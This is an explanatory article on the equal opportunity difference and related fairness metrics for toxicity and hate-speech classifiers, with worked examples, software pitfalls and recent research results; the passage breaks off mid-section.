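# Equal opportunity difference as a fairness metric for toxicity and hate-speech classifiers

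## Toxicity classifiers and the idea of equal opportunity

The equal opportunity difference (DEO) compares how well a classifier works for different demographic groups. For a toxicity or hate-speech classifier, it is usually the gap between groups in the share of truly toxic texts that the classifier catches. If a classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments about one group and 70% of those about another, the DEO is 10 percentage points. The underlying idea comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which dealt with decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Applying it to online speech takes some care, because a wrong decision about a comment may hurt its author, its readers or the people it describes.

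### What a toxicity classifier does

A toxicity classifier gives a piece of text a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text it rates as more likely to be toxic. The operator picks a threshold, and the software flags every text whose score passes it. How to respond to a high score is a separate choice. For example, a plugin for the forum software Discourse can ask the user whether they really want to post, or it can flag the post. The result also depends on the model. With the plugin's default thresholds, the standard model flags an affectionate sentence containing a swear word, but a model for severe toxicity does not.

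That plugin runs on Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, opened in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. It says tools built on the service include one that helps moderators review comments, one that gives people feedback as they type and a browser extension that lets readers set how much toxicity they see.

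Researchers also used Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how they did so. In 83 papers it was a system to test against, and in 50 it was used to measure toxicity in online discussions. The other 90 concerned language models. Of these, 29 used Perspective to filter toxic text out of training data, and 61 used it to evaluate the models, for instance by scoring their output.

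Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection of comments that was half toxic and half not. Hardly any real comment section has that proportion, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of comments with that score are toxic. Researchers then turned the scores into yes-or-no labels at cut-offs such as 0.7, often without reporting the cut-off.

Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool as a reason. Large language models that moderators instruct in plain words are taking over much of the work. The prompt defines the forbidden content, lists the permitted labels and includes the text to judge, and the model returns its verdict. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four such models on hate speech, asking each for a label, a confidence score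 between 0 and 1 and a reason. An operator can change the rule by rewriting the prompt, without retraining the model. Discourse customers already use a language-model feature that each community can adapt to its own norms.

The largest platforms are doing the same. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes early tests of tools built on large language models. By June, people familiar with the plan had told the Financial Times that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests (reported in Chinese by 凤凰网科技, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, 2026).

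Opinions differ on how well this is going. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays complaints from Meta staff that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both could be true. An average can improve while one group's posts fare worse, and the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) names inherent bias among the risks that companies need to guard against. (The board reviews how Meta enforces its content rules.)

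### The four outcomes of a decision

A classifier either flags a comment or doesn't, and a human judges the same comment either toxic or not, so an evaluator comparing the two can find four possible outcomes. The counts below are for an invented batch of 1,000 comments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Truly non-toxic | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
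| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all comments that are truly toxic, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used a real test set with a similar base rate. Human raters labelled 9.6% of its 31,866 comments, taken from Wikipedia's discussion pages, as toxic.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the false negative rate (FNR), the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The TPR is calculated only from the toxic comments and the FPR only from the harmless ones.

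Accuracy is misleading when toxic comments are rare. This classifier is right 93.5% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time and catch no toxic comments. Many evaluators therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of harmless comments left alone. It is 87.5% for this classifier and 50% for one that never flags anything.

If half of the 1,000 comments were toxic instead, and the TPR and FPR stayed the same, the classifier would flag 400 toxic comments and 25 harmless ones. The share of comments flagged would rise from 12.5% to 42.5%, although the classifier would be no better or worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Much of the case for equal opportunity as a fairness criterion is that the share flagged can change with the proportion of toxic comments even when the error rates do not.

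### Why group differences became a concern

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw found that early versions of their classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 Wikipedia comments labelled by human raters. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in 0.5% of comments overall. With so few harmless examples, the model treated the word as a sign of toxicity. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues name "muslim" as another term that toxicity models had wrongly tied to abuse. They add that such associations can come from who uses a site, the raters' biases or how researchers picked comments for labelling.

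Who the error harms depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues describe three cases. If the site deletes every comment above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss any topic in which the word "gay" naturally comes up. If moderators read all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" are reviewed and published sooner, while other comments wait longer. If the site publishes reviewed comments in batches, the same biased model may not harm commenters at all.

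Classifiers can also fail a group by missing abuse aimed at it. Hartmann and colleagues describe both failures in Perspective, which over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs (insults that the targeted group now uses itself) and under-detects hate against marginalised groups. Newer models still have this problem. *When to Invoke* (2026), a paper on language models as judges of toxicity, gives an example of how scores can vary with the demographic group, with values of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.78. At a threshold of 0.7, the first and third scores would lead to a flag and the second would not.

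### Three definitions of fairness

Hardt and colleagues compared three criteria for whether a classifier treats groups equally. They write Ŷ for the classifier's decision, Y for the true outcome and A for the group. In toxicity classification, Ŷ = 1 means that the classifier flags a text, Y = 1 means that the text is toxic, and A = 0 and A = 1 are two groups.

Demographic parity requires that the classifier flag the same share of texts in each group, whatever their true labels:

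Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalized odds requires the decision to be independent of the group once the true label is fixed. With two labels and two groups, that comes to a pair of equations, one for y = 1 (equal TPRs) and one for y = 0 (equal FPRs):

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)

Equal opportunity keeps only the equalized odds equation for y = 1. Hardt and colleagues think of Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. This interpretation fits awkwardly when the positive class is toxic text. A classifier with equal TPRs but very different FPRs satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds. The DEO measures how far a classifier is from satisfying equal opportunity.

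They prefer equalized odds and equal opportunity to demographic parity mainly because a perfect classifier always satisfies the first two. If every decision matches the true label, the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 0% in every group. The same classifier can fail demographic parity because the share of texts it flags in each group equals that group's base rate, and base rates differ.

The share of comments labeled toxic can differ a lot between groups. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that in one collection, 57.4% of the 868 comments containing the word "gay" were labeled toxic, against 9.6% of all comments. A classifier that reproduced those labels exactly would flag about 498 of the 868. To match the overall share of 9.6%, it could flag only 83 of them and would miss at least 415 comments labeled toxic. It could also reach parity by flagging far more of the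 other comments, nearly all of them harmless.

Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity can hide bad decisions. A lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, and still satisfy demographic parity by accepting the same percentage of each. A moderator could similarly flag 10% of the comments about each group, carefully selecting the toxic ones for one group but choosing more or less at random for the other. Hardt and colleagues expect this to happen by itself where a group has little training data. Equal opportunity would expose the problem, since the TPR would be far lower for the carelessly moderated group.

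They also argue that equalized odds changes companies' incentives. A company cannot meet the criterion with a classifier that works well only for the majority, so it has a reason to collect better data on the groups it serves badly. This shifts the burden of poor classification from those groups to the company.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a useless classifier can also satisfy equalized odds. A classifier that flags nothing has a TPR and FPR of 0% in every group, so it meets the condition as fully as a perfect one. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this, and their method looks for the most accurate classifier among those that meet the condition. A DEO of zero therefore means little without the underlying rates.

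High accuracy does not guarantee a small gap either. Wang and Song tested four language models, all with a balanced accuracy above 95%, on sentences that were identical except for the name of the group. The groups were women, Muslims, immigrants and four others. One model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than it missed the same statements about the other six groups on average, and another did so by 4.4 points. Since the FNR is one minus the TPR, these are equal opportunity gaps of the same size. In 22 of the 30 sentences where the worse model made this error, it explained the remark about women as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, but recognised the same words about some other group as an attack on that group. The test showed little of the old problem with false alarms. Gaps in false alarms do appear in the full collection these sentences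 come from, but Wang and Song attribute them to reclaimed slurs, which the collection includes for only some groups and which the identical sentences therefore left out.

### Three inputs, and how often researchers use them

To check equalized odds or equal opportunity, an evaluator needs the classifier's decision, the true label and the group for each text. The calculation doesn't use the wording of the text or the workings of the model. This is convenient when a company keeps its model secret, but it also limits the evaluation. There can be problems with each of these three inputs.

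The decision depends on the threshold and the version of the model. Hartmann and colleagues cite other researchers who ran a well-known set of prompts through a later version of Perspective, which Jigsaw had retrained without notice. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number classified as toxic fell by 49%.

In toxicity data, the true label is a person's opinion of a text. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, but no later event settles whether a comment was toxic. Borkan and colleagues adopt a fairness definition close to equalized odds and acknowledge that it assumes reliable labels, which some applications lack. The perfect classifier in Hardt and colleagues' argument is therefore one that always agrees with the raters. If the raters were too quick to call comments about gay people toxic, this classifier would repeat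 their mistake and still show a gap of zero.

Websites often have no demographic information about the people who write or read comments, so Dixon and colleagues grouped comments by the identity terms they contain. Their approach tests whether a model works equally well on comments containing the word "gay", for example, rather than whether it works equally well for gay people.

Most studies of hate-speech detection do not fully address these problems. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported a fairness or bias analysis. This count includes any kind of fairness analysis, so the share that compared TPRs between groups may well be smaller. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report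 such an analysis. Even so, more of the 56 studies reported what their models cost to run (44.6%) than fully reported a fairness or bias analysis.

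## How the difference is calculated for two groups and for many

With two groups, the equal opportunity difference takes a single subtraction:

DEO = TPR(B) − TPR(A)

TPR(A) and TPR(B) are the true positive rates of the two groups. Many researchers publish only the absolute value, |TPR(B) − TPR(A)|, which shows the size of the gap but not which group is worse off.

### From a labelled test set to a number

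Suppose an evaluator has a test set of comments, each with a toxicity label and a group label. The evaluator runs the classifier on every comment, applies the threshold and sets aside the comments that raters labelled non-toxic. The evaluator then counts the remaining comments in each group and how many of those the classifier flagged. In the invented example below, some comments are about group A, some are about group B and the rest name no group.

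| Group | Toxic comments | Flagged | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |
| B | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |
| No group named | 400 | 340 | 0.85 |
| All | 640 | 528 | 0.825 |

The signed DEO of B against A is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, and the absolute DEO is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. At group A's rate, the classifier would have caught 32 of the 40 toxic comments about group B, four more than the 28 it did catch. Because the gap is only four comments, the rate for group B is uncertain.

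### Combining more than two groups

Three groups have three gaps between them, here 0.10 (A and B), 0.05 (A and no group) and 0.15 (B and no group). Researchers usually want one number instead. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing and found 26 measures that compare a model's performance across groups. They fit 22 of these into three families, which compare the groups in pairs, compare each group with some background, or use all the groups' scores at once. Within a family, the measures differ only in the score they start from and in how they compare the scores.

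The table applies several of these methods to the example.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B against A, absolute | 0.80 − 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Largest gap | 0.85 − 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Average gap over all pairs | (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15) / 3 | 0.10 |
| Sum of distances from the overall TPR | 0.025 + 0.125 + 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Average distance from the overall TPR | 0.175 / 3 | 0.058 |

So the same classifier, on the same 640 comments, has a gap of anywhere from 6 to 17.5 points, depending on how it is calculated. The largest gap is the easiest to explain, but it tends to be too high when groups are small, since chance alone pushes their rates apart. The averages can hide one badly served group among many well served ones. Signed differences extend to several groups only with further choices, because their value depends on which group comes first and positive and negative gaps cancel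 out when averaged.

The methods can also give conflicting results about whether a classifier has got better or worse. Suppose a second classifier catches only 140 of the 200 toxic comments about group A and performs as before on the rest. This classifier is worse overall, but the gap between A and B falls from 0.10 to zero, which looks like perfect fairness. The largest gap stays at 0.15 and the average over pairs stays at 0.10. Only the two measures that use the overall TPR get worse, and the sum rises from 0.175 to about 0.24.

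Czarnowska and colleagues point out that any single number loses information about how each group contributes to it, and they describe a version of the background comparison that keeps the groups' results separate. For a handful of groups, the simplest remedy is to publish each group's TPR and the counts behind it, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

### The equality differences

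The sum of distances from the overall rate comes from Dixon and colleagues, who call it an equality difference. They calculate it once for each kind of error:

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNR(t)|

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

The sum runs over a list of identity terms. FNR(t) is the false negative rate for texts that contain the term t, and FNR is the rate for the whole test set. The distances are the same for FNRs as for TPRs, so the first formula gives 0.175 for the example. Only equalized odds uses the second formula.

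Dixon and colleagues applied the formulas to 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. They made the sentences by putting identity terms into templates, such as "I hate all" followed by the name of a group. To turn scores into decisions, they set each model's threshold where its FPR and FNR were equal on ordinary comments. Every term went into every template, so each term had the same number of sentences and the overall rate was the plain average of the terms' rates.

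Real comments are less evenly distributed across groups. In the example, 400 of the 640 toxic comments name no group, and they raise the overall TPR to 0.825, close to their own rate of 0.85. If the three sets of comments were the same size, the overall TPR would be 0.783 and the sum would be 0.167, even though the classifier's TPR for each group would not change. An equality difference therefore depends partly on the make-up of the test set.

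The equality difference also grows with the number of groups, because the formula sums the distances without dividing by the number of terms. Fifty terms that each lie 0.02 from the overall rate give a total of 1.0. Two groups with TPRs of 0.90 and 0.50 give a total of only 0.40, although the second group is much worse off than any of the fifty. Equality differences are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same list of terms.

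When two groups make up the whole test set, the false negative equality difference equals the absolute DEO. The overall false negative rate lies between the two groups' rates, so their distances from it add up to the gap between them.

### What to compare a group with

Evaluators who want a separate figure for each group have to choose a reference. The next table gives the signed difference for groups A and B against four possible references.

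| Reference | Group A (TPR 0.80) | Group B (TPR 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| The other named group | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Comments naming no group | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Background set (everything outside the group) | −0.036 | −0.133 |
| The whole test set | −0.025 | −0.125 |

Group B does badly against all four references. Group A is 10 points ahead or up to 5 points behind, depending on the reference, and nothing about the classifier determines which reference to use.

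Comparing a group with the whole test set understates the difference, because the group's own comments are part of the reference and pull its rate towards the group's. The resulting difference equals the difference from the background set multiplied by the share of toxic comments that lie outside the group. That share is 600 out of 640 for group B, which shrinks the difference by only about 6%, and 440 out of 640 for group A, which shrinks it by almost a third. The comparison therefore understates a badly served group's problem more when the group is larger.

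Czarnowska and colleagues suggest choosing the reference to fit the question. The whole test set suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a model does worse on one group than in general. If the question is whether disadvantaged groups fare worse than a privileged one, the privileged group is the right reference, and only the disadvantaged groups should be compared with it. The result also depends on how evaluators sample or generate their test data. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019), which describes fairness work on a product in use, praises equality of opportunity as a guide but finds that this choice leaves "significant wiggle room" in the calculation.

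### One abbreviation for two measures

The abbreviation DEO has at least two meanings. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020), a paper on image classifiers, uses it for "difference in equality of opportunity", the absolute gap between two groups' FNRs, which equals the absolute gap between their TPRs. *De-Biased Representation Learning for Fairness with Unreliable Labels* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) similarly expands DEO as "difference of equal opportunity".

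But in *A Differentiable Distance Approximation for Fairer Image Classification* (Rosa, Drummond and Harandi, 2022), DEO stands for "difference of equalized odds". For each true class, Rosa and colleagues find the largest gap between any two groups in the rate of correct decisions, then report either the maximum or the average over the classes. Suppose the classifier in the example, whose largest TPR gap is 0.15, also had a largest FPR gap of 0.25. Its DEO would be 0.15 under the first meaning. Under the second, it would be 0.25 using the maximum or 0.20 using the average.

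The abbreviation EOD is also ambiguous. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the equalized odds difference, the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. In the paper's appendix of detailed results, however, EOD stands for "equal opportunity difference".

Even the full name can mislead readers about which rate is compared. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) uses a toxic-comment filter as its example and describes equality of opportunity in terms of gaps in false positive rates.

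If a paper reports only an equalized odds difference, and defines it as the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, the TPR gap can be no larger than that number. A value of 0.05 therefore means the TPR gap is small, but a value of 0.30 is much less informative, because the TPR gap could be anywhere from zero to 0.30.

### What the software returns

Most evaluators use a ready-made function, and the common ones do not all return the DEO. In Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for measuring fairness, the function for the equalized odds difference calculates the TPR gap and the FPR gap separately and returns the larger. *Common fairness metrics*, part of Fairlearn's user guide, runs the function on 18 records in three groups and gets 1.0, the worst possible value. The groups' TPRs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, so the largest TPR gap is only 0.2. The 1.0 is the FPR gap, and it comes from only three records.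 One group has two negative records, both misclassified, and another has one, classified correctly.

The guide explains equal opportunity but gives no code for it. A user who picks the most similar function will get 1.0 instead of the correct answer, 0.2. Calculating the true positive rate (TPR) for each group and subtracting gives the correct answer.

TorchMetrics, another Python library, has a function named after equal opportunity, but it returns a ratio. According to Lightning AI's *Group Fairness*, the library's documentation for these measures, the function divides the lowest TPR by the highest. The three-group example gives 0.70 / 0.85, or about 0.82. The function labels the result with the numbers of the two groups, starting with the one with the lowest TPR, so the user can see which groups are furthest apart. A ratio of 1 means equality and 0 means the greatest possible inequality,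 the reverse of a difference, so a user who mistook 0.82 for a difference would think the classifier was very unfair.

Ratios also depend on which rate the evaluator uses. The classifier misses 30% of the toxic comments about group B and 15% of those that name no group. This gives a TPR ratio of 0.82, which makes the gap look fairly small, and an FNR ratio of 2, which makes it look large. The difference is 0.15 with either rate, which is a good reason to prefer it.

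In the documentation's own example, the function returns 0 even though the classifier gets all six texts right. All the positive texts belong to one group, so the other group's TPR is zero divided by zero, which the software evidently treats as zero. A small group in a toxicity test set could easily have no toxic comments either. Its TPR is then undefined, and an evaluator should exclude the group and report the exclusion.

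TorchMetrics can also return each group's rates of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Dividing a group's true positive figure by the sum of its true positive and false negative figures gives its TPR, and the DEO is the difference between two groups' TPRs.

### What hate-speech papers publish

Recent papers on hate speech use several of these conventions. Two of them use a collection from the D-Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, in which each short text has a hate-speech score and labels for the groups it targets. Ding and colleagues counted a text as hate speech if its score was above 0.5. They compared two ways of fine-tuning language models, or training them further for this task, using two models. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set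 of added weights and needs much less computation. They did not find that LoRA was consistently less fair than full fine-tuning.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, added a third method. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the texts about each group, such as women or trans men. They then subtracted the original model's weights from each copy's, multiplied all the differences by the same scaling factor and added them to the original weights. Besides the Berkeley data, they used Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments with toxicity labels.

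Their two main fairness measures are the gap in the share of texts flagged and EOD, which here means equalized odds difference, the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. The table gives the worst-group EOD values. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and single figures are point estimates.

| Model and data | Groups | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, Berkeley | Gender | 0.00–0.18 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.00–0.09 |
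| LLaMA2-7B, Berkeley | Race | 0.00–0.07 | 0.00–0.11 | 0.00–0.13 |
| DistilBERT, Civil Comments | Gender | 0.62–0.64 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.34 |
| DistilBERT, Civil Comments | Race | 0.26–0.35 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Civil Comments | Gender | 0.06–0.08 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.13–0.14 |

Task arithmetic clearly improves fairness for DistilBERT and lowers accuracy by about one percentage point or less. With Qwen, full fine-tuning has the smallest gap and the highest accuracy. On the Berkeley data, the intervals overlap too much to support any ranking. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that task arithmetic substantially reduces EOD there too. The average over the gender groups does fall as the scaling factor rises above 0.3, but a lower average doesn't establish that the worst-case gap is smaller. Compared with full fine-tuning, task arithmetic improved fairness for five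 of the seven gender groups and only three of the eight racial groups.

They also tried adding a single group's weight difference to the fully fine-tuned model. Adding the difference for men steadily lowered the average EOD across the gender groups. Adding the difference for Native Americans raised the average EOD across the racial groups, while accuracy barely changed.

The lower limits of zero in the Berkeley rows are implausible. With seven or eight groups, the largest gap is zero only if every group has the same TPR and the same FPR, which is very unlikely when the smallest gender group has 59 texts, only some of them hateful.

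It is also not fully clear which groups the paper compares. Its formula for EOD covers two groups, but a proof in its appendix uses the largest gap over all pairs. The paper also reports a separate EOD for each group, which requires a reference that the formula does not specify.

None of these numbers is an equal opportunity difference, though some are probably close to one. DistilBERT's worst EOD for gender after full fine-tuning is above 0.6, but the shares of comments it flags differ by at most 0.11 between groups. Most comments in Civil Comments are harmless, so an FPR gap of 0.6 would make those shares differ far more. The EOD is therefore almost certainly a TPR gap, which was not apparent from the model's accuracy of about 95%.

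Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, stay closer to equal opportunity but reverse the scale. They report one minus the largest gap in recall (another name for the TPR), so 100% means no gap. They asked language models whether posts from Twitter and Gab were offensive, and compared the results by the race of the people targeted. With no examples in the prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 85.6%, a gap of 14.4 points. With ten randomly chosen examples, it scored 80.5%, a gap of 19.5 points. Another model, UL2, scored 100% in two set-ups, but its overall performance was worse than a random classifier's, and Aguirre and colleagues disregard fairness scores from models that perform so badly.

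The equality differences are also still used. In *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) calculated them for tweets in five languages, comparing two groups of authors at a time, such as male and female. With two groups, their false negative equality difference is the absolute DEO. They also added the false negative and false positive equality differences together, but models with different DEOs can have nearly the same total. On Portuguese tweets split by the author's gender, two of their classifiers had totals of 0.182 and 0.180 but DEOs of 0.099 and 0.055.

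## Which error the metric counts: missed abuse or wrongly flagged speech

Up to now the positive class has been toxic text, so a gap has meant that a classifier misses more abuse for one group than for another. An evaluator can instead make harmless text the positive class, and the same subtraction then measures how much the share of harmless comments that get flagged differs between groups. The two versions can give completely different results for the same classifier.

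### What the good outcome is for a comment

In Hardt and colleagues' loan example, applicants who would repay should have the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. To apply this to comments, an evaluator must decide what corresponds to the loan.

The favorable outcome could be staying online. The author of a harmless comment is then like a borrower who would repay a loan, and a flag is like a rejection letter. The evaluator compares how often the classifier leaves harmless comments unflagged in each group. That rate is 1 minus the false positive rate (FPR), so the gap between two groups is the same size as the gap between their FPRs.

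The benefit could also be protection from abuse. In that case, flagging a toxic comment provides the benefit, and the people the comment attacks are the ones who deserve it. The evaluator compares the true positive rate (TPR), the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, across the groups attacked.

Google's online course module *Fairness* says that equality of opportunity suits cases with a clear preferred label, such as "qualified" in university admissions. Where both labels matter equally, it suggests equalized odds instead. Moderation seems much closer to the second case, which may be why researchers have not settled on one version of the metric.

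### One name, two error rates

Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, define equality of opportunity as equal false positive rates. They assume that scoring above the threshold is bad for the user, as when a comment is flagged or a loan application is rejected. They note in a footnote that the criterion can also mean equal false negative rates.

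By contrast, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, define equality of opportunity as equal FNRs and call equal FPRs predictive equality. *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models* (2021), a case study of hate-speech detection, also defines equal opportunity by the TPR. It advises users to choose a measure according to the error they want to penalise more.

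Some papers give the FPR gap a separate name. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) keeps "equal opportunity difference" for TPRs and calls the FPR gap the "Equal Mis-Opportunity Difference". *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses "Equal Revocation of Opportunity", but its formula divides the number of wrongly flagged people by the size of the whole group, including true positives and false negatives. The result therefore depends on the base rate. If the FPR is 5% in both groups, the value is 4.5% for a group in which 90% of cases are truly negative and 2.5% for a group in which half are.

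### Two classifiers on which the versions disagree

Suppose two classifiers each judge 1,000 comments about group C and 1,000 about group D. In each batch, 100 comments are toxic.

| Classifier | Group | TPR | FPR | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | 0.80 | 0.05 | 20 | 45 |
| First | D | 0.80 | 0.15 | 20 | 135 |
| Second | C | 0.80 | 0.05 | 20 | 45 |
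| Second | D | 0.90 | 0.15 | 10 | 135 |

For the first classifier, the TPR version gives a gap of zero and the FPR version gives 0.10. An evaluator who looked only at toxic comments would judge the classifier fair, although it wrongly flags three times as many comments about group D.

The second classifier has a gap of 0.10 on both versions of the metric, but in opposite directions. Group C is worse off by TPR, because the classifier misses twice as much of the abuse aimed at it as it does for group D, while group D is worse off by FPR. Reporting only the absolute value would hide the difference in direction.

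The second classifier is also better than the first. It catches ten more toxic comments about group D and otherwise gives the same results, yet its TPR gap is wider.

### Why identity words raise both rates

We would expect the second pattern from a classifier that treats an identity word as a sign of toxicity. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the word adds 0.1 to the score of any comment containing it. A toxic comment that would have scored 0.65 now scores 0.75 and is caught. A harmless comment that would have scored 0.62 now scores 0.72 and is flagged too. In effect, comments containing the word face a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.7. The group's TPR and FPR both go up, and on the TPR version of the metric alone, the bias looks like better protection.

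Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to detect toxic online comments. Among comments containing "african", "african american" or "black", the classifier correctly labeled 94.2% of the toxic ones but only 59.5% of the non-toxic ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of about 40%.

Bias linked to group words doesn't always reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found an average false positive ratio of 0.58 across the names of social groups, from 0.03 for "Buddhist" to 1.00 for "bisexual". Texts mentioning groups that people stereotype as cold and incompetent were more likely to produce both false positives and false negatives. A shift in scores can't explain that by itself, since it would raise one kind of error and lower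 the other. The classifiers must also have been worse at telling hateful from harmless texts about those groups.

### Who bears each error

The argument for comparing FPRs starts with the harm to people whose comments are wrongly removed. Someone whose harmless comment about being Muslim is removed loses a chance to be heard that other people keep. Such losses are also numerous, because most comments are harmless. If 100 of every 1,000 comments are toxic, an FPR gap of 0.10 affects 90 comments, while a TPR gap of 0.10 affects 10.

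The argument for comparing TPRs is based on the harm that missed abuse does to its targets. *Fairly Accurate* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2025) describes moderation as a good that protects targets from toxic content. A gap in false negative rates between targeted groups may therefore be an issue of distributive justice, meaning the fair sharing of benefits and burdens. One missed threat can also do more harm than nine wrongly flagged jokes, so counting errors isn't enough to decide which kind matters more.

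Missed abuse is also the more visible problem in some current models. In Wang and Song's test, GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, 8 of the 13 statements about Black people that it wrongly flagged used reclaimed slurs. On the identical sentences, the excess was 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

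The models' failure to detect hate against women was harder to correct. Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech to the prompt that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess FNR for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in one model and from 4.4 to 2.6 in another, but neither drop was statistically significant. An evaluator who compared only FPRs would not have seen the largest gap in the experiment.

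The choice between the two versions also depends on what a site does with flagged comments. The TPR matters more if a human moderator checks each one, and the FPR matters more if the site deletes them automatically. The choice also depends on whether the group label describes a comment's author or its target.

A philosophical paper, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), objects to equal FPRs altogether. It argues that people wrongly take a higher FPR to mean a higher risk of error, when different base rates alone can produce it. Suppose a classifier scores every comment 0.2 or 0.8 and flags the 0.8s. It is well calibrated, so 20% of the comments scoring 0.2 and 80% of those scoring 0.8 are toxic. If 500 of the 1,000 comments about one group score 0.8, the FPR is 20% (100 of 500 harmless comments). If only 100 of the 1,000 comments about another group score 0.8, the FPR is about 3% (20 of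 740). In both groups, however, 20% of the flagged comments are harmless.

The objection applies equally to TPRs, which are 80% and 31% in this example. It is a good reason not to treat a gap as proof that the model is biased, but a weaker reason to ignore the gap, because people writing harmless comments about the first group still have a fifth of them removed.

### Equalizing false positives in language-model classifiers

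*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), by researchers at Google, measures fairness by the false positive rate (FPR). It treats a toxic label as the disadvantage and requires classifiers to flag harmless comments at the same rate for every group.

The study used two classifiers built on PaLM 2 S, a language model from 2023. The prompted classifier asks the model whether a comment is toxic and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The embedding-based classifier uses the same prompt but passes the numbers from the model's last layer to a simple statistical model, trained on labelled comments, which decides whether the comment is toxic. The data came from Civil Comments, with 405,130 comments for training, 21,293 for choosing the threshold and 21,577 for testing. A comment counted as toxic if any rater had called it toxic, so false positives are flagged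 comments that no rater had called toxic.

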